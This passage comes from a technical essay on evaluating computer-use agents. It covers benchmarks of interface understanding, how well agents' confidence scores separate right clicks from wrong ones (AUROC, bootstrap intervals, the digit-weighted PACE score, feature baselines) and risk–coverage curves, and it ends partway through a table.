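The last two columns compare Qwen2.5-VL-7B with UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a version that its developers trained further to operate software. The training raised the model's scores on procedure, but its knowledge of controls and layouts appeared to decline, and its score on the effect questions fell from 52% to 22%, slightly below the 25% that guessing would give. Shi and colleagues suspect that training for tasks made the model worse at following the format of a question. If so, some of the decline reflects trouble with the format rather than a lack of knowledge, and we can't tell from the scores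 how much.

Training can also raise scores. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Mobile-Agent-v3.5* that their model GUI-Owl-1.5 scored 75.5% on the benchmark, slightly above o3's 73.3%. They had trained it on question-and-answer data from software manuals and user forums, and on predicting how an interface will change. This probably taught it real facts about software, but it also gave it practice on tasks similar to the benchmark's.

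### Does understanding lead to success?

The best evidence that an agent understands an interface comes from giving it knowledge and measuring how its performance changes. UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed 24.8% of OSWorld tasks on its own. When Shi and colleagues added a written plan to each task description, it completed 28.2% with plans written by people and 30.8% with plans written by o3. The gain is modest, but the agent was the same in every condition, so the plans probably caused it.

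This agent failed some tasks in all of 32 attempts. In one, it had to turn comma-separated text into a table in LibreOffice Writer. The dialog had "Tabs" selected as the separator, and the agent wrote that this "perfectly matches our need to separate by commas". Given the correct procedure, it chose the right option and completed the task. Its clicks had been accurate, but it had misread a setting, and its reasoning showed no sign of doubt.

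Shi and colleagues also ran a more direct but less convincing test, turning 39 of their questions into small tasks that depend on the same knowledge. For example, one question was whether search results were restricted to Japan, and the matching task was to apply that restriction. All five models they tested failed every task whose question they had answered incorrectly. The researchers conclude that knowledge is necessary for success but not sufficient.

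However, the models also failed almost every task for which they had answered correctly. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 20% of those tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 8.3% and GPT-5-Chat 5.6%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Doubao-V-Pro completed none. There were only 39 tasks, so if each model tried each task once, the five models together had at most twelve successes. Gemini failed every task, so its failures after wrong answers are not evidence about understanding. For GPT-5-Chat, 5.6% means one success in 18 or two in 36. In the second case, only three tasks had a wrong answer, and a model that succeeds once in 18 attempts will fail three in a row about 84% of the time.

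The claim that understanding is necessary is plausible, since an agent that doesn't know what a toggle does will usually need luck to set it correctly. But this experiment mostly shows that the models were bad at carrying out the tasks, a failure Shi and colleagues attribute largely to grounding. The same test would be much more informative with an agent that clicks accurately.

### Other benchmarks of understanding

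MMBench-GUI has four levels, from understanding a screen to working across several applications. The first level has 3,582 questions, with an easy, a medium and a hard one for each of 1,194 screenshots. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 wrote them, two OpenAI models checked and corrected them in turn, and people inspected a sample. Each question comes with the whole screenshot, without markers, so the model also has to find the relevant part.

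InternVL3-72B did best, with 79% on easy questions and 76% on hard ones. The results are split by platform and difficulty, not by kind of knowledge, so they rank models broadly but don't show whether a weak model has trouble with the system's state or with what its controls do.

The absolute scores are also hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues multiply the credit for each right answer by a factor that depends on the number of options, m:

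$$\alpha = \frac{m-1}{m}$$

Questions have four to six options, so a perfect model would score between 75% and 83.3% under the formula. Yet InternVL3-72B scored 83.57% on the easy iOS questions, which is above that maximum. Some of the published scores must come from a different calculation, so it is safer to use them to compare models than to read them as percentages of questions answered correctly.

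*AutoGUI-v2* (2026) makes appearance even less useful as a clue. Its 2,753 tasks centre on groups of controls or regions that look alike but do different things. In the outcome questions, a model has to predict the result of interacting with a highlighted element, and the wrong options include the outcomes of its lookalikes. Models often chose these. In other tasks, a model has to locate a region from either a description or its function. UGround-V1-7B, a specialised grounding model, found 89% of regions from a description but only 65% from their function. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 78% on both, so UGround seems to depend more on having a description.

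An agent may understand a screen in one language but not in another. *MPR-GUI* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) asked models the same questions about matching phone screenshots in six languages. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered 85% of the questions about what controls do in English, 82% in Thai, 54% in Russian and 53% in Japanese. Thai was generally the hardest language for the other models, so this order is odd and may be partly noise. Still, an evaluator shouldn't assume that a model that knows the English version of an application also knows the versions in other languages.

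### Adding confidence and action

None of these scores shows whether a model knows which of its answers are wrong. Kumar and colleagues measured confidence and clicks but did not ask models what the controls do. Shi and colleagues compared answers with actions in their 39 tasks but did not record confidence. The design below combines the two approaches to test whether an agent knows what it doesn't understand. Neither group has tried it.

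1. The evaluator puts an application into a saved state and marks one control on the screenshot.
2. The agent answers a question about what the control does and states how likely its answer is to be right.
3. In a new session, without the marker or the question, the agent receives an instruction that involves the same control. It gives a confidence score for its click and then clicks.
4. A script or a person checks both where the click landed and what it changed.

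The new session matters because the question itself may give the agent a hint. If the options mention archiving, the agent may act more carefully than it otherwise would.

Suppose a mail program archives the selected message when the user clicks an icon of a box with a downward arrow. The agent believes that the icon deletes the message and reports a confidence of 0.90. When the evaluator instructs it to "click the icon of a box with a downward arrow", the agent clicks the icon, and the point-in-box rule correctly marks the click as right. Anyone who looked only at clicks would conclude that the agent was confident and correct, even though it was wrong about what the icon does.

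The misunderstanding shows up when the instruction is "delete this message". The agent clicks the same icon, the message disappears from the inbox and the agent reports success. Another screenshot doesn't reveal the mistake, because the inbox looks as the agent expected. The message still exists, which matters if the user wanted it gone because it contained a password.

Suppose instead that the agent had given its answer a confidence of 0.40. It would still be wrong about the icon, but it would have a reason to hold the pointer over it and read the label, or to ask the user.

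### Cross-tabulating the results

The ten clicks in the novel application from the running example show how to combine the results. Suppose the evaluator asked a question about the target control of each click, and the agent answered correctly for clicks 1, 2, 6, 7 and 9. Click 3, on the archive icon, was correct even though the agent misunderstood the control. In the table, the agent counts as confident if its score for the click was at least 0.80, an arbitrary cut-off.

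| | Confident in the click | Not confident in the click |
|---|---|---|
| **Understood the control** | Clicks 1, 2 and 6 (two right) | Clicks 7 and 9 (one right) |
| **Misunderstood the control** | Clicks 3, 4 and 5 (one right) | Clicks 8 and 10 (none right) |

The agent was confident in three of the five clicks on controls it understood and in three of the five on controls it misunderstood. At least at this cut-off, its confidence therefore did not help predict whether it understood a control. Clicks 3, 4 and 5 are the dangerous ones, because a rule to stop when unsure would have allowed all three.

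The table also shows that four of the six wrong clicks were on controls the agent misunderstood. The other two, clicks 6 and 9, were on controls whose function it knew, so it probably missed for some other reason, such as poor aim. A zoom tool might fix those two, while a user manual would be more likely to help with the other four.

An evaluator should also make the same table using the confidence the agent gave to its answers. An agent may be quite unsure what an icon does when asked, yet still click on it with a confidence score of 0.90. In that case, it can recognise its ignorance, but this has no effect on its confidence when it acts. An evaluator can detect this only by collecting both scores.

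### Guessing

A model that knows nothing will still get a quarter of four-option questions right. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses blindly on the others, its expected accuracy p on questions with m options is:

$$p = k + \frac{1-k}{m}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{p - 1/m}{1 - 1/m}$$

The effect questions have four options, so m is 4, and the correction lowers o3's score from 75% to about 66% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 50% to 33%. MMBench-GUI's factor doesn't fully correct for guessing, since a model that guessed on every four-option question would still score about 19% instead of zero. The formula is itself only a rough guide because models can often rule out one or two options without knowing the answer.

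Guessing distorts the cross-tabulation more than it distorts an overall score. If an agent knows 60 of 100 controls, guesses on the other 40 and correctly reports low confidence in those guesses, about ten of them will be right by luck. The table will list those ten as controls that the agent understood but was unsure about, so the agent will look underconfident even though its doubts were justified.

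One way to reduce lucky guesses is to ask about each control three times, with different wrong options, and count it as understood only if all three answers are right. With four options per question, independent random guesses would pass 1 time in 64. A model's guesses are unlikely to be independent, though, since whatever led it to choose an option the first time may do so again.

Another remedy is to remove the options. Shi and colleagues did this for the questions on function, state and layout, and had three models judge the written answers. o3 dropped from 85% to between 55% and 57%, depending on the judge, and Claude Sonnet 4 from 79% to between 47% and 49%. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to the greater difficulty of recalling and expressing an answer, and note that o3 still came first. That may be right, but options that give away part of the answer would produce the same drop.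 Shuffling the options hardly changed the scores, which rules out only a preference for certain positions. A working agent never has four options on its screen, so I would trust the written answers more as a measure of what it knows, provided that people check the judges.

### Questions written by a model

When a model writes the questions, it may pass its mistakes on to the answer key. An agent that correctly disagrees with the key will then seem confidently wrong. A model might also find its own questions easier than other models do.

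The evidence that models have an advantage on questions they wrote is weak. Claude 3.7 wrote the first version of every MMBench-GUI question, yet it came last of the seven models at every difficulty, scoring 39% on the easy questions. Wang and colleagues had trouble extracting answers from some models' replies, which might partly explain the low scores. Chen, Li and colleagues compared questions from GPT-4o with questions from Gemini 2.5 Pro and found no consistent difference in how three models performed on them.

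Filtering questions with a model can also bias these results. Shi and colleagues removed the questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B could answer without the screenshot, then tested the same model on the rest. This removed some questions it would have got right from general knowledge, so its score may be slightly too low compared with the others. An evaluator can avoid this by filtering with a model that is not in the test. They can also avoid most problems with the answer key by using next screenshots wherever the effect of an action is visible.

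### Markers that make the screen easier

A red box around a control removes the need to find it, but also directs the model's attention to it. In real use, the agent has to notice by itself that a button is greyed out or that a dialog has the wrong separator selected. The LibreOffice agent might well have answered correctly if asked, with a box drawn around "Tabs", whether that was the right setting for commas. So a marked question tests what a model can say about a control once it is looking at it, which is probably more than it uses while working.

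An evaluator can measure the difference by asking each question twice, once with the marker and once with a description such as "the second icon from the right in the toolbar". If the agent succeeds only with the marker, it knows the control but has trouble finding it. The action in step 3 of the design above also has no marker, which is another reason to include it.

### Correct answers from convention

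A bin icon means "delete" in almost every application, so a model can predict its effect in a program it has never seen. The benchmark will count this as understanding. The prediction is reasonable, since people also rely on conventions when they open new software. But it is based on what the icon usually means, so it will fail in an application that uses the icon differently.

For example, an agent that has learned that a toolbar icon near "Reply" usually removes a message will be right about many programs but wrong about this mail program. Its accuracy on conventional controls would be little evidence of whether it had noticed the exception.

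Evaluators can separate knowledge of a program from reliance on convention by including controls that break the usual pattern and reporting results on them separately. The lookalike groups in AutoGUI-v2 serve a similar purpose, because elements that look the same cannot all follow the same convention. Confidence scores can also help. An agent that relies on convention in an unfamiliar program has less evidence than one that knows the program, so it should be less confident, particularly about actions it cannot undo. If it gives 0.90 confidence both to a bin icon in a program it knows and to an ambiguous box icon in one it doesn't, its score reflects how familiar the icon looks rather than how much it knows about the application.

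## How well confidence separates right actions from wrong ones (AUROC)

Once every action has a label and a confidence score, an evaluator can check whether the right actions tend to have the higher scores. The usual measure is AUROC. Take one right click and one wrong click at random. AUROC is the probability that the right one has the higher score, with a tie counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_R\, n_W}\sum_{i \in R}\,\sum_{j \in W}\Big(\mathbf{1}[c_i > c_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[c_i = c_j]\Big)$$

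R is the set of correct clicks, W is the set of incorrect clicks, n_R and n_W are their sizes, and c is the confidence score.

### Counting pairs in the twenty clicks

In the familiar application, eight clicks were right and two were wrong, which gives 16 pairs of one right and one wrong click. Click 7, which was wrong, had a confidence of 0.75. Six of the right clicks had higher confidence and two (clicks 8 and 9) had lower. Click 10, the other error, had the lowest confidence, below all eight right clicks. So 14 of the 16 pairs are in the correct order, and the AUROC is 0.875.

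In the novel application, four clicks were right and six were wrong, which makes 24 pairs of one right and one wrong click. Clicks 1, 2 and 3 had higher confidence than every wrong click, giving 18 correctly ordered pairs. Click 7 had higher confidence than clicks 8, 9 and 10 but not clicks 4, 5 and 6, which adds three more. The total is 21 of 24, so the AUROC is again 0.875.

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", and calculating that area gives the same answer. The curve plots the share of right clicks above a confidence threshold against the share of wrong clicks above it, as the threshold falls from 1 to 0. In the familiar application, the curve rises to 0.75 before the first wrong click, moves halfway across at click 7, rises to 1 with clicks 8 and 9, and moves the rest of the way across at click 10. The area under it is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1, or 0.875.

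### What the number leaves out

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If the agent divided all its confidences by ten, so that its surest click had a confidence of 0.095, the AUROC would still be 0.875. A high AUROC therefore doesn't mean that actions given 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

AUROC also doesn't depend on how common errors are. The agent was right twice as often in the familiar application as in the novel one, but AUROC is the same for both. A supervisor who checked the five least confident clicks in each application would find two errors in the familiar one and four in the novel one.

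Published papers differ in which class they call "positive". Kumar and colleagues count errors as positives and use risk scores, where a higher number means that the click is more likely to be wrong. AUROC stays the same as long as both the label and the score are reversed, because the wrong click has the higher risk exactly when the right click has the higher confidence. Reversing only one of them turns 0.875 into 0.125, so a value far below 0.5 is a reason to check the code before theorising about the model. Some low values are real, though, and an evaluator who wants to reverse such a score should make that decision on separate data.

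### Putting an interval on it

Ten clicks are too few for a precise AUROC, and a 95% interval shows how imprecise the estimate is. Evaluators usually compute the interval with the bootstrap. They draw a new set of clicks at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recompute AUROC. They repeat this a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Drawing the right and wrong clicks separately is safer, because otherwise some draws contain no errors and AUROC is undefined for them.

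The familiar application has only two errors, clicks 7 and 10, so the calculation can be done by hand. A quarter of the draws contain click 7 twice and have an average AUROC of 0.75. Half contain each error once and average 0.875. The remaining quarter contain click 10 twice and always have an AUROC of 1. Variation among the right clicks widens the spread, and the 95% interval runs from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect separation).

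The size of the smaller class limits how precisely AUROC can be estimated. ScreenSpot-V2 has 1,272 items, but POINTS-GUI-G-8B gets 95.5% of them right, which leaves only about 57 errors to compare with its correct answers. When several clicks belong to one task, they are not independent, so the evaluator should resample whole tasks. To compare two confidence scores, the evaluator computes the AUROC of both on each resample and reports a confidence interval for the difference.

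The intervals that Kumar and colleagues print beside their best results are much too narrow to show how much those results would vary with a different set of clicks. They split each dataset at random into a calibration part (20%) and a test part (80%), repeated this 50 times, and resampled the 50 results. Because the clicks stay the same throughout, the intervals measure only how much the result depends on the split. For Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence on ScreenSpot-V2, the printed interval is 0.965 to 0.968. A rough calculation from the number of clicks gives a margin of about 0.02 on either side, which makes the interval more than ten times as wide.

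The same caution applies to their significance tests. On ScreenSpot-Pro with POINTS-GUI-G-8B, the best score beat the runner-up by 0.007, with a p-value around 10⁻¹⁵. The gap clearly holds when the same 1,581 clicks are reshuffled, but it might well disappear on new clicks.

### Twenty-seven scores on open models

ARGUS, a benchmark by Kumar and colleagues, is the widest comparison of confidence scores for clicks. They ran four open models (Qwen2.5-VL 7B and 72B, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and POINTS-GUI-G-8B) on all four grounding datasets, which gives 16 settings. For every item, the model produced its most probable click, five randomly sampled answers, three answers to reworded instructions and three answers to altered screenshots (stronger colours, added noise or heavier compression). From these records, Kumar and colleagues computed 27 scores in seven families.

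The table shows the best AUROC in each family on ScreenSpot-Pro.

| What the score uses | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | POINTS-GUI-G-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 0.883 | 0.889 | 0.877 | 0.881 |
| Attention (which earlier tokens the model drew on) | 0.846 | 0.806 | 0.812 | 0.779 |
| Token probabilities | 0.873 | 0.804 | 0.780 | 0.780 |
| Token probabilities combined with agreement between samples | 0.865 | 0.741 | 0.837 | 0.780 |
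| Repeated sampling | 0.817 | 0.505 | 0.814 | 0.637 |
| Reworded instructions or altered screenshots | 0.734 | 0.735 | 0.767 | 0.614 |
| Asking the model | 0.682 | 0.654 | 0.582 | 0.620 |

Methods based on hidden states had the highest AUROC in 13 of the 16 settings, and the best of them scored at least 0.76 in every setting. Asking the model how confident it was did worst, with a best AUROC of 0.52 to 0.72 depending on the setting. Repeated sampling was inconsistent. It worked well for the small Qwen model but was no better than chance for the large one.

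Most of the leading hidden-state scores are small classifiers, one of them plain logistic regression. The rest measure how far the model's internal state lies from its usual state on correct clicks. This distance is nearly useless on its own. Its AUROC was 0.386 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ScreenSpot-Pro. Subtracting the state's distance from a general background, so that the score reflects only what is unusual about correct clicks, raised the AUROC to 0.859. This correction helped in all 16 settings.

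There are two reasons to discount the hidden-state results a little. These scores are trained on the labelled clicks in the calibration part, whereas asking the model needs no labels, so an evaluator without a few hundred labelled clicks from similar software could not reproduce the results. The table also lists the score with the best test result in each family, and the best of several scores will look slightly better than it would on fresh data.

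### Eight scores on three commercial models

Kumar and colleagues could compute only eight of the scores for GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, the best score was one of the same three. Two of these come from asking the model for its confidence, with a one-stage or a two-stage prompt. The third is the share of sampled clicks that land within 50 pixels of the main click.

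| Model | Score | ScreenSpot-V2 | ScreenSpot-Pro | OSWorld-G | UI-Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Asked, one stage | 0.556 | 0.711 | 0.703 | **0.723** |
| | Asked, two stages | 0.618 | 0.674 | **0.770** | 0.678 |
| | Agreement of samples | **0.798** | **0.735** | 0.619 | 0.715 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Asked, one stage | 0.524 | 0.695 | 0.478 | 0.516 |
| | Asked, two stages | **0.648** | 0.604 | 0.549 | 0.520 |
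| | Agreement of samples | 0.508 | **0.731** | **0.616** | **0.651** |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Asked, one stage | **0.966** | 0.817 | **0.880** | 0.636 |
| | Asked, two stages | 0.959 | **0.856** | 0.806 | 0.740 |
| | Agreement of samples | 0.596 | 0.732 | 0.659 | **0.791** |

AUROC varies more between models than between confidence scores. With the best score chosen for each dataset, it ranges from 0.79 to 0.97 for Gemini, but only from 0.62 to 0.73 for Sonnet. The one-stage prompt averaged 0.684 over the three commercial models, against 0.597 for the two Qwen models and 0.539 for the two open models specialised in grounding. Kumar and colleagues suggest that training for grounding may weaken a model's ability to report its confidence, and that the commercial models may have some extra capability of this kind. The three commercial models differ so much that their average doesn't describe any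 of them well.

Sonnet's AUROC for agreement on ScreenSpot-V2 was 0.508 and hardly varied between splits. Its samples probably landed in the same place almost every time, whether right or wrong. Nearly every pair of a right and a wrong action would then tie on agreement, which keeps AUROC close to 0.5.

Gemini's AUROC of 0.966, the highest in the study, comes from 273 scored clicks in a subset of 300. The clicks fall into two groups. The first has 125 clicks with a mean risk score of 0.059, and 95.2% of them (119) were right. The second has 148 clicks with a mean risk score of 1.000, and 2.0% of them (3) were right. Giving every click in a group the same score produces an AUROC of about 0.968, so the finer differences in risk score did not improve the AUROC.

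Kumar and colleagues conclude that the signal is real. But they report that Gemini didn't state its confidence in about half of its calls, and that their parser recorded these as missing. At that rate, only about 150 clicks here would have had a score. Omissions may have been rarer on this dataset, or some missing answers may have been given the maximum risk score at a later stage. The second explanation would fit the fact that 54% of the scored clicks have that score. If that happened, a reply in the wrong format would have counted as both wrong and unconfident, and AUROC would partly measure whether Gemini followed the format. The paper doesn't give enough detail to rule this out, but the item-by-item records it promises to release should.

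All three companies have since released newer models, and there are newer grounding models too. *GroundCascade* (2026), a paper on when to get a second opinion about a click, cites successors such as UI-Venus-2. The figures in ARGUS are therefore a guide to how these scores behave, but an evaluator would have to measure a current model directly.

### Which errors are the worst ones

AUROC, like the point-in-box rule, ignores how far a click missed. To see which scores also reflect this distance, Kumar and colleagues sorted only the missed clicks by risk. They then removed the riskiest clicks step by step and tracked the average miss distance of the rest, measured in target sizes on a logarithmic scale. The error is the area between this curve and the one produced by removing the clicks in order of their true miss distance, farthest first. A score that ranks the misses perfectly has an error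 of zero.

The best error detector also ranked severity best in 2 of the 16 open-model settings, both involving POINTS-GUI-G-8B. Hidden-state classifiers were best at detecting errors in 13 settings but best at ranking severity in only 4. In 11 settings, the best severity score came from comparing several of the model's answers, either repeated samples or answers to altered inputs. This makes sense because the hidden-state classifiers learn only from right-or-wrong labels, whereas clicks scattered across the screen are direct evidence that a miss could be large.

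The figure of 2 in 16 exaggerates the disagreement. For POINTS-GUI-G-8B on ScreenSpot-V2, the winners were two classifiers on the same hidden states, with AUROCs tied at 0.843. Comparing families of methods instead of individual methods raises the agreement to 5 in 16, which is still low.

*ConClick* (2026) uses a program that detects interface elements to check whether each wrong click from ten grounding models landed on another element or on the background. This distinction may be a closer measure of harm than distance is. An evaluator could compute AUROC separately for the wrong clicks that hit another element.

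### Weighting the digits of a coordinate

The scores based on token probabilities in ARGUS mostly treat a model's answer like any other text. But in a coordinate, an error in the first digit moves the click much further than an error in the last. *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?* introduces a confidence score based on this difference, Place-Aware Coordinate Entropy (PACE).

As the model writes each digit, it assigns a probability to every possible token. The entropy H of these probabilities measures how undecided it is. H is 0 if one digit has all the probability, and about 2.30 if all ten digits are equally likely. PACE averages the entropies with weights given by each digit's place value v, which is 100, 10 or 1 for a three-digit coordinate:

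$$\text{PACE}_\alpha = -\frac{\sum_k v_k^{\alpha}\, H_k}{\sum_k v_k^{\alpha}}$$

Because of the minus sign, a higher score means more confidence. The standard setting is α = 1, which gives the hundreds digit 90% of the weight. With α = 0, all digits count equally.

Two clicks in the statistics program Stata by EvoCUA-8B, an open computer-use model, show the effect. The paper gives the entropies of the hundreds and units digits and both averages, and the tens entropies can be calculated from these.

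| | Hundreds | Tens | Units | Plain average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right click | 0.19 | 1.75 | 2.29 | 1.41 | 0.35 |
| Wrong click | 2.06 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 1.90 |

For the right click, the weighted average is (100 × 0.19 + 10 × 1.75 + 2.29) / 111, or 0.35. The model was confident about the general area and uncertain only about the last few pixels. For the wrong click, it split its probability between places 100 units apart. The plain average ranks the wrong click as the more certain one, and weighting corrects this. When asked whether its click was correct, the model gave a probability of 0.98 in both cases.

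The table compares PACE with other scores on ScreenSpot-Pro for the three main agents. Every score refers to the same clicks.

| Score | EvoCUA-8B | MAI-UI-8B | UGround-V1-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for a rating from 1 to 10 | 0.395 | 0.423 | 0.463 |
| Asking whether the click is correct | 0.435 | 0.760 | 0.736 |
| Scatter of ten sampled clicks | 0.724 | 0.673 | 0.810 |
| Entropy of the whole reply | 0.763 | 0.769 | 0.847 |
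| Entropy of the coordinate digits, unweighted | 0.847 | 0.759 | 0.876 |
| PACE | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.900 |

PACE came first for all three agents, and it uses only numbers the model already computed while writing the click. The ratings from 1 to 10 were worse than chance. Most of PACE's advantage over sampling comes from using only the coordinate digits, and the weighting adds 0.022 AUROC on average. For EvoCUA-8B, the bootstrap interval on the gain from weighting runs from −0.007 to 0.026, so the weighting may not help that agent on this dataset. The intervals for the other two agents exclude zero.

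Clicks in consumer software were harder to judge. On ScreenSpot-V2, PACE scored 0.803 for EvoCUA-8B, 0.777 for UGround-V1-7B and 0.596 for MAI-UI-8B, even though EvoCUA-8B and MAI-UI-8B get over 90% of the clicks right. Warnings are also less useful when errors are rare. *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?* reports precision–recall results, which summarise what share of the flagged clicks are really wrong as more clicks are flagged. For EvoCUA-8B, the figure was 0.841 on ScreenSpot-Pro and 0.309 on ScreenSpot-V2. Random flagging would give about 0.65 and 0.09, the share of errors in each set. So PACE does much better than chance in consumer software, but most of its alarms there would still be false.

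PACE detects large misses better than small ones. For errors at least 150 units from the target, its AUROC was between 0.876 and 0.950 for the three agents. For errors within 50 units, it was between 0.706 and 0.789, and the unweighted version did better for two of the three. When the click and the target lie in the same block of 100 units, the hundreds digit gives little information about the error, and the tens digit is usually the most informative.

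PACE works only if the model writes coordinates on a fixed scale, with each digit as a separate token. With Qwen2.5-VL-32B, whose coordinates are pixel positions in screenshots of varying size, weighting lowered AUROC by 0.012 on ScreenSpot-Pro and 0.025 on ScreenSpot-V2. PACE also needs token probabilities, which the three commercial models in ARGUS don't provide. The eight agents in the wider comparison are all open models, and only one has more than 8 billion parameters.

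### Scores that track something other than the agent's knowledge

A good AUROC shows that a score separates right clicks from wrong ones in one set of data, but not why it does. Small targets are harder to hit, so a score that is just lower for small targets will have an AUROC above 0.5. An evaluator could produce the same score by measuring the targets, without using any information from the agent.

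Screen resolution can have the same effect. Anthropic's interface shrinks large screenshots to 1,568 pixels on the longer side, and Kumar and colleagues resized theirs to match. On a screen 3,840 pixels wide, a 24-pixel icon shrinks to about 10 pixels, and Sonnet will probably miss it more often. A confidence score that simply fell as resolution rose would then appear to detect Sonnet's errors.

The identity of the application may be the most misleading of these features. Suppose a score ignores the individual click and gives 0.9 to every click in the familiar application and 0.5 to every click in the novel one. Across both applications, 12 of the twenty clicks are right and 8 are wrong, which makes 96 pairs of one right and one wrong click. The score orders 48 pairs correctly because the right click comes from the familiar application and the wrong one from the novel application. It orders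 8 pairs incorrectly because the reverse is true. The remaining 40 pairs are ties, each counted as half a correct pair, which adds 20.

| Score | Familiar application | Novel application | Both pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's confidence | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.81 |
| Name of the application only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

The score can't distinguish between any two clicks in the same application, but an evaluator who saw only its pooled AUROC of 0.71 might think it reflects some self-knowledge. The agent's own confidence separates right actions from wrong ones well within each application, but less well when the applications are pooled, because it doesn't reflect the change in difficulty between them.

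Whether tracking such features counts as self-knowledge depends partly on the definition. Someone who says "I often miss small buttons" knows something about themselves, but that won't help them notice when they have misread the icon on a large button, which is the more likely problem in unfamiliar software.

An evaluator can find out how much of an AUROC comes from simple features with a baseline:

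1. For each click, record the target's width and height, the resolution of the screenshot, the application, and whether the reply followed the requested format.
2. On the calibration part of the data, fit a simple model, such as logistic regression, that predicts from these features alone whether the click is right.
3. Compute the AUROC of its predictions on the test part, and compare it with that of the agent's confidence on the same clicks.
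4. Compute the agent's AUROC again using only pairs from the same application with targets of similar size.

If the baseline reaches 0.80 and the agent's confidence reaches 0.82, the agent has shown very little. If confidence still separates the pairs in step 4, the agent has some information about the individual click. The baseline can use facts the agent doesn't have, such as the exact size of the target box, because it is meant to explain the agent's score rather than replace it.

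Neither Kumar and colleagues nor *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?* reports a baseline of this kind. The "scale-only baseline" in ARGUS compares Qwen2.5-VL models with 7 and 72 billion parameters, so "scale" there means model size. The omission matters most for the hidden-state scores. A model's internal state after it has read a screenshot probably reflects which program is on the screen. If the random splits put clicks from the same 23 ScreenSpot-Pro applications into both the training and test data, a classifier could learn which programs' clicks usually fail and use that to score the test clicks. Some of the AUROC of 0.88 might come from that. PACE has no training step, so its result is less exposed to this problem, but target size or application could still account for part of it.

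This concern arises in practice with agents that work in text. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small model to state, at each step, how likely it was to complete the whole task. Its confidence reached AUROCs of 0.681 and 0.722 on two sets of text-based games and 0.850 in a simulated shop. A baseline that used only the step number and the length of the model's output did better on both sets of games (0.787 and 0.855) but worse in the shop (0.799). After Hathidara removed the part of the confidence that these two features could predict, the AUROCs were 0.626, 0.677 and 0.811. The training had therefore taught the model something beyond these features, but less than the original AUROCs suggested. In experiments by Lin and colleagues, agents' stated confidence also did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

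## Error rates when the agent may hold back (risk–coverage curves)

AUROC measures whether an agent's confidence ranks right clicks above wrong ones. For a user, the more practical questions are how many clicks will still be wrong if the agent acts only when it is confident enough, and how much it will leave undone. An evaluator can answer both from the labelled clicks by picking a confidence threshold and treating every click at or above it as carried out and the rest as held back. The evaluator then counts the wrong clicks in the first group and all the clicks in the second.

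Coverage is the share of clicks carried out. Selective risk is the error rate among them. For n clicks with confidence scores c and a threshold τ:

$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[c_i \ge \tau], \qquad \text{risk}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i \ell_i\,\mathbf{1}[c_i \ge \tau]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[c_i \ge \tau]}$$

Here ℓ is the loss on a click, usually 1 if it was wrong and 0 if it was right. The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold moves. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) developed the theory of this trade-off, and *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied it to neural networks. The same definitions are now used wherever a model may decline to answer. For example, *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026)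 uses them for language models that check scientific claims.

### Two curves from twenty clicks

The curve shows the agent's error rate as it carries out its clicks in order of confidence, starting with the surest. The error rate after each click is the number of errors so far divided by the number of clicks so far.

| Coverage | Threshold | Familiar: errors | Familiar: selective risk | Novel: errors | Novel: selective risk |
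|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.95 | 0 of 1 | 0 | 0 of 1 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.92 | 0 of 2 | 0 | 0 of 2 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.90 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.88 | 0 of 4 | 0 | 1 of 4 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.85 | 0 of 5 | 0 | 2 of 5 | 0.40 |
| 60% | 0.80 | 0 of 6 | 0 | 3 of 6 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.75 | 1 of 7 | 0.14 | 3 of 7 | 0.43 |
| 80% | 0.70 | 1 of 8 | 0.13 | 4 of 8 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.60 | 1 of 9 | 0.11 | 5 of 9 | 0.56 |
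| 100% | 0.55 | 2 of 10 | 0.20 | 6 of 10 | 0.60 |

A user who will accept at most 15% wrong clicks can let the agent do 90% of the work in the familiar application but only 30% in the novel one. AUROC is 0.875 for both, so it does not show this difference.

Selective risk doesn't always rise with coverage. In the familiar application, it falls from 0.14 at 70% coverage to 0.11 at 90%, because clicks 8 and 9 were right, which changes the error rate from one in seven to one in nine. A threshold of 0.60 is therefore better than 0.75 here, since the agent acts more often and has a lower error rate.

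An agent cannot always operate at every point on its risk–coverage curve. If it gives every click the same score, such as 0.8, it can only carry out all of them or none. Gemini 3.1 Pro comes close to this on ScreenSpot-V2, where more than half of its scored clicks have nearly the same risk score, so a threshold can hardly separate them.

### The area under the curve

AURC, the area under the risk–coverage curve, summarizes the curve in one number. With ten clicks, it is the average of the ten selective risks, and lower is better. AURC is 0.058 on the familiar application and 0.323 on the novel one.

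Most of that difference is unrelated to self-knowledge. Even an agent that ranked every correct click above every wrong one would have to make some wrong clicks as coverage approached 100%, and it would start making them at lower coverage in software where it fails more often.

| | Familiar | Novel |
|---|---|---|
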